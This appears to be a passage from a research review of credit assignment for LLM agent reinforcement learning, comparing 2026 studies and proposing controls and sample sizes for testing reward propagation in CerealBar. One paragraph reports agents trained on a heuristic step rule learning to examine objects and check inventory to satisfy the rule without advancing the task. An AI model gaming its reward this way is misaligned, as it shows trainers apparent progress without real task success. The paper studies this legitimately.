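Aligned credit beat shuffled credit by 2.12 points when credit was based on evidence and by 3.12 when it was based on answer text. Shuffled evidence credit still did better than training on the final answer alone, so almost a third of the benefit of evidence credit did not depend on crediting the right search. Without the shuffled version, Huang and colleagues could have attributed that whole benefit to accurate credit. Shuffled answer-text credit did worse than giving no such credit.

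A similar test gave a larger drop in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its method combines credit for a whole attempt with credit for each step, and relies more on the step's own credit when the agent's response was unusually surprising. The method succeeded on 96.88% of simulated household tasks, compared with 93.05% for the best fixed mixture and 88.54% when the mixing weights were shuffled within each attempt. Varying the weights in the wrong places was therefore worse than not varying them. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of only one trained model, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

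Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, found the opposite. Their agents handled customer requests in a simulated shop, and a program checked the final state of the shop's database. The researchers distributed the credit for each outcome in different ways across the same recorded attempts, then made a single training update with each method. Spreading credit evenly over all turns gave an average score of 0.563. Concentrating it on turns where the database visibly improved gave 0.510, and random turns gave about the same, both slightly below the untrained agent's 0.522.

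Their explanation is that success required a chain of five to eight tool calls, such as finding the customer, the order and the replacement product. Only the final change to the database counted as visible progress, so the rest of the chain received no targeted credit. In a second set of tasks, Zhou and colleagues spread the same total credit over more turns. Training with credit on a single turn scored 4.8 percentage points lower than training with credit on all turns. The gap fell to 1.7 points when the credit covered every step the checker could detect, and it disappeared when every tool call received some credit.

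These results may be compatible, because precise credit may help only when the other necessary actions still receive some. Huang and colleagues kept the credit for the final answer on the whole attempt and added search credit to it, so every part of the chain received some credit. Zhou and colleagues moved a fixed amount of credit from many turns to a few. The next-reward rule is closer to Huang and colleagues' method, because propagating a reward doesn't reduce the rewards that other actions already have.

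Heuristic credit can also help at first and do harm later. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple rule that scored a step as 1 if it was valid, had some effect and did not repeat an earlier step with the same result, and as 0 otherwise. Agents trained with this rule were ahead of those trained with the ordinary method at the tenth iteration but then fell behind. They had learned to look around, examine objects and check their inventory more often, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. A test of propagation should therefore run for several rounds and track behaviour that praise copied to earlier actions could encourage, such as detours.

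Shuffling the propagated rewards can be a weak test in CerealBar because most of the feedback is positive, about 93% in the last round. If propagated rewards had the same mix, shuffling would leave 87% of the signs unchanged, and agents trained with and without shuffling would see almost identical data. Feedback from the first round would work better, since only about 70% of the signs would match. Another useful control would give +1 to every action that receives a propagated reward. If an agent trained this way did as well as one trained on the propagated rewards, the next-reward rule would be adding examples but no useful information about which earlier actions were right.

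### Credit for a first action

A related question is whether an early action should get credit for its own quality or for what happens afterwards. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, studied this with a model that is given a picture and writes a program to draw it. The model is then given the program's output and gets one chance to correct the program. Local credit scores the first program by its own drawing, while downstream credit scores it by the corrected drawing.

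After 50 training steps, 90.0% of first programs ran under local credit, compared with 89.3% under downstream credit. But corrections raised the drawings' similarity score by only 0.0002 under local credit, compared with 0.0098 under downstream credit. After 75 steps, corrections made the drawings slightly worse under local credit and raised the score by 0.0121 under downstream credit. Local credit rewarded first programs for their own quality, but the model did not learn to improve on them.

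Tian and colleagues also applied both kinds of credit to the same 8,000 recorded attempts, and the first action's credit changed sign in 21.4% of them. CerealBar researchers could make the same comparison without training anything, by having judges rate a sample of unrewarded actions on their own merits and checking how often the ratings conflict with the next reward. A conflict would not always mean that the propagated reward was wrong, because a turn that looks poor may set up a good route.

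The second action raises a different problem because it starts from the first one's result. Scoring the correction by its final drawing, instead of by its improvement over the first, changed the sign of its credit in 37.2% of attempts, and both training runs that scored it this way collapsed at around step 26. A CerealBar follower that recovers from a wrong turn presents a similar problem. The leader may press "good" because the situation has improved, and the next-reward rule would then assign that reward to the wrong turn as well. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and one kind of task, and the comparison of corrections used only 150 test pictures.

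### Removing credit at one timescale

Researchers can also remove one source of credit at a time. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, combined three timescales in an agent for simulated household tasks:

- long-term credit from the final outcome
- short-term credit from the reply to each action, such as "Nothing happens" or "You pick up …"
- medium-term penalties when several recent replies in a row show no progress

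The full method scored 95.31. Removing either signal lowered the score by about four points, to 91.40 without the short-term credit and 90.95 without the medium-term penalties. With neither signal, the score was 91.99, slightly higher than with either one alone. The signals may work only in combination, or the differences may be partly noise. Modest changes to the strength of the short-term credit also moved the score a lot, from 94.86 at 0.5 to 93.03 at 1.0 and 95.31 at 1.5.

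A similar comparison for CerealBar would train one agent on direct rewards, one on propagated rewards and one on both, with the same demonstrations and safeguards. The agent trained on only propagated rewards would be the most informative. If it outperformed an agent trained on demonstrations alone, propagated rewards would be useful even without direct ones. If it did not, any gain from combining the two would need another explanation.

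### Applying these tests to human feedback

Programs computed the signals in these 2026 studies from known evidence, database changes, fixed replies or the similarity of two pictures. Unlike human feedback, these signals have no reaction delay, include no mistaken button presses and do not become stricter as the agent improves. The studies offer good test designs, but their effect sizes are weak evidence of how much propagation would help when a person gives the feedback.

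Tests with people also need to be larger than those in CerealBar. Suppose two agents are each right about 80% of the time. Researchers would need about 6,300 judged instructions per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points at the 5% significance level. With 800 per agent, the difference would have to be about 5.6 points for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

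Judging would cost less than collecting the games. Suhr and Artzi paid seven cents per judgement, so 6,300 judgements would cost about $440 for each agent. But the instructions would have to come from around 450 games, or more if the same leader's instructions tend to succeed or fail together. One large comparison in the second or third round would use those games better than several small ones, because in later rounds both agents may be close to the same performance ceiling.
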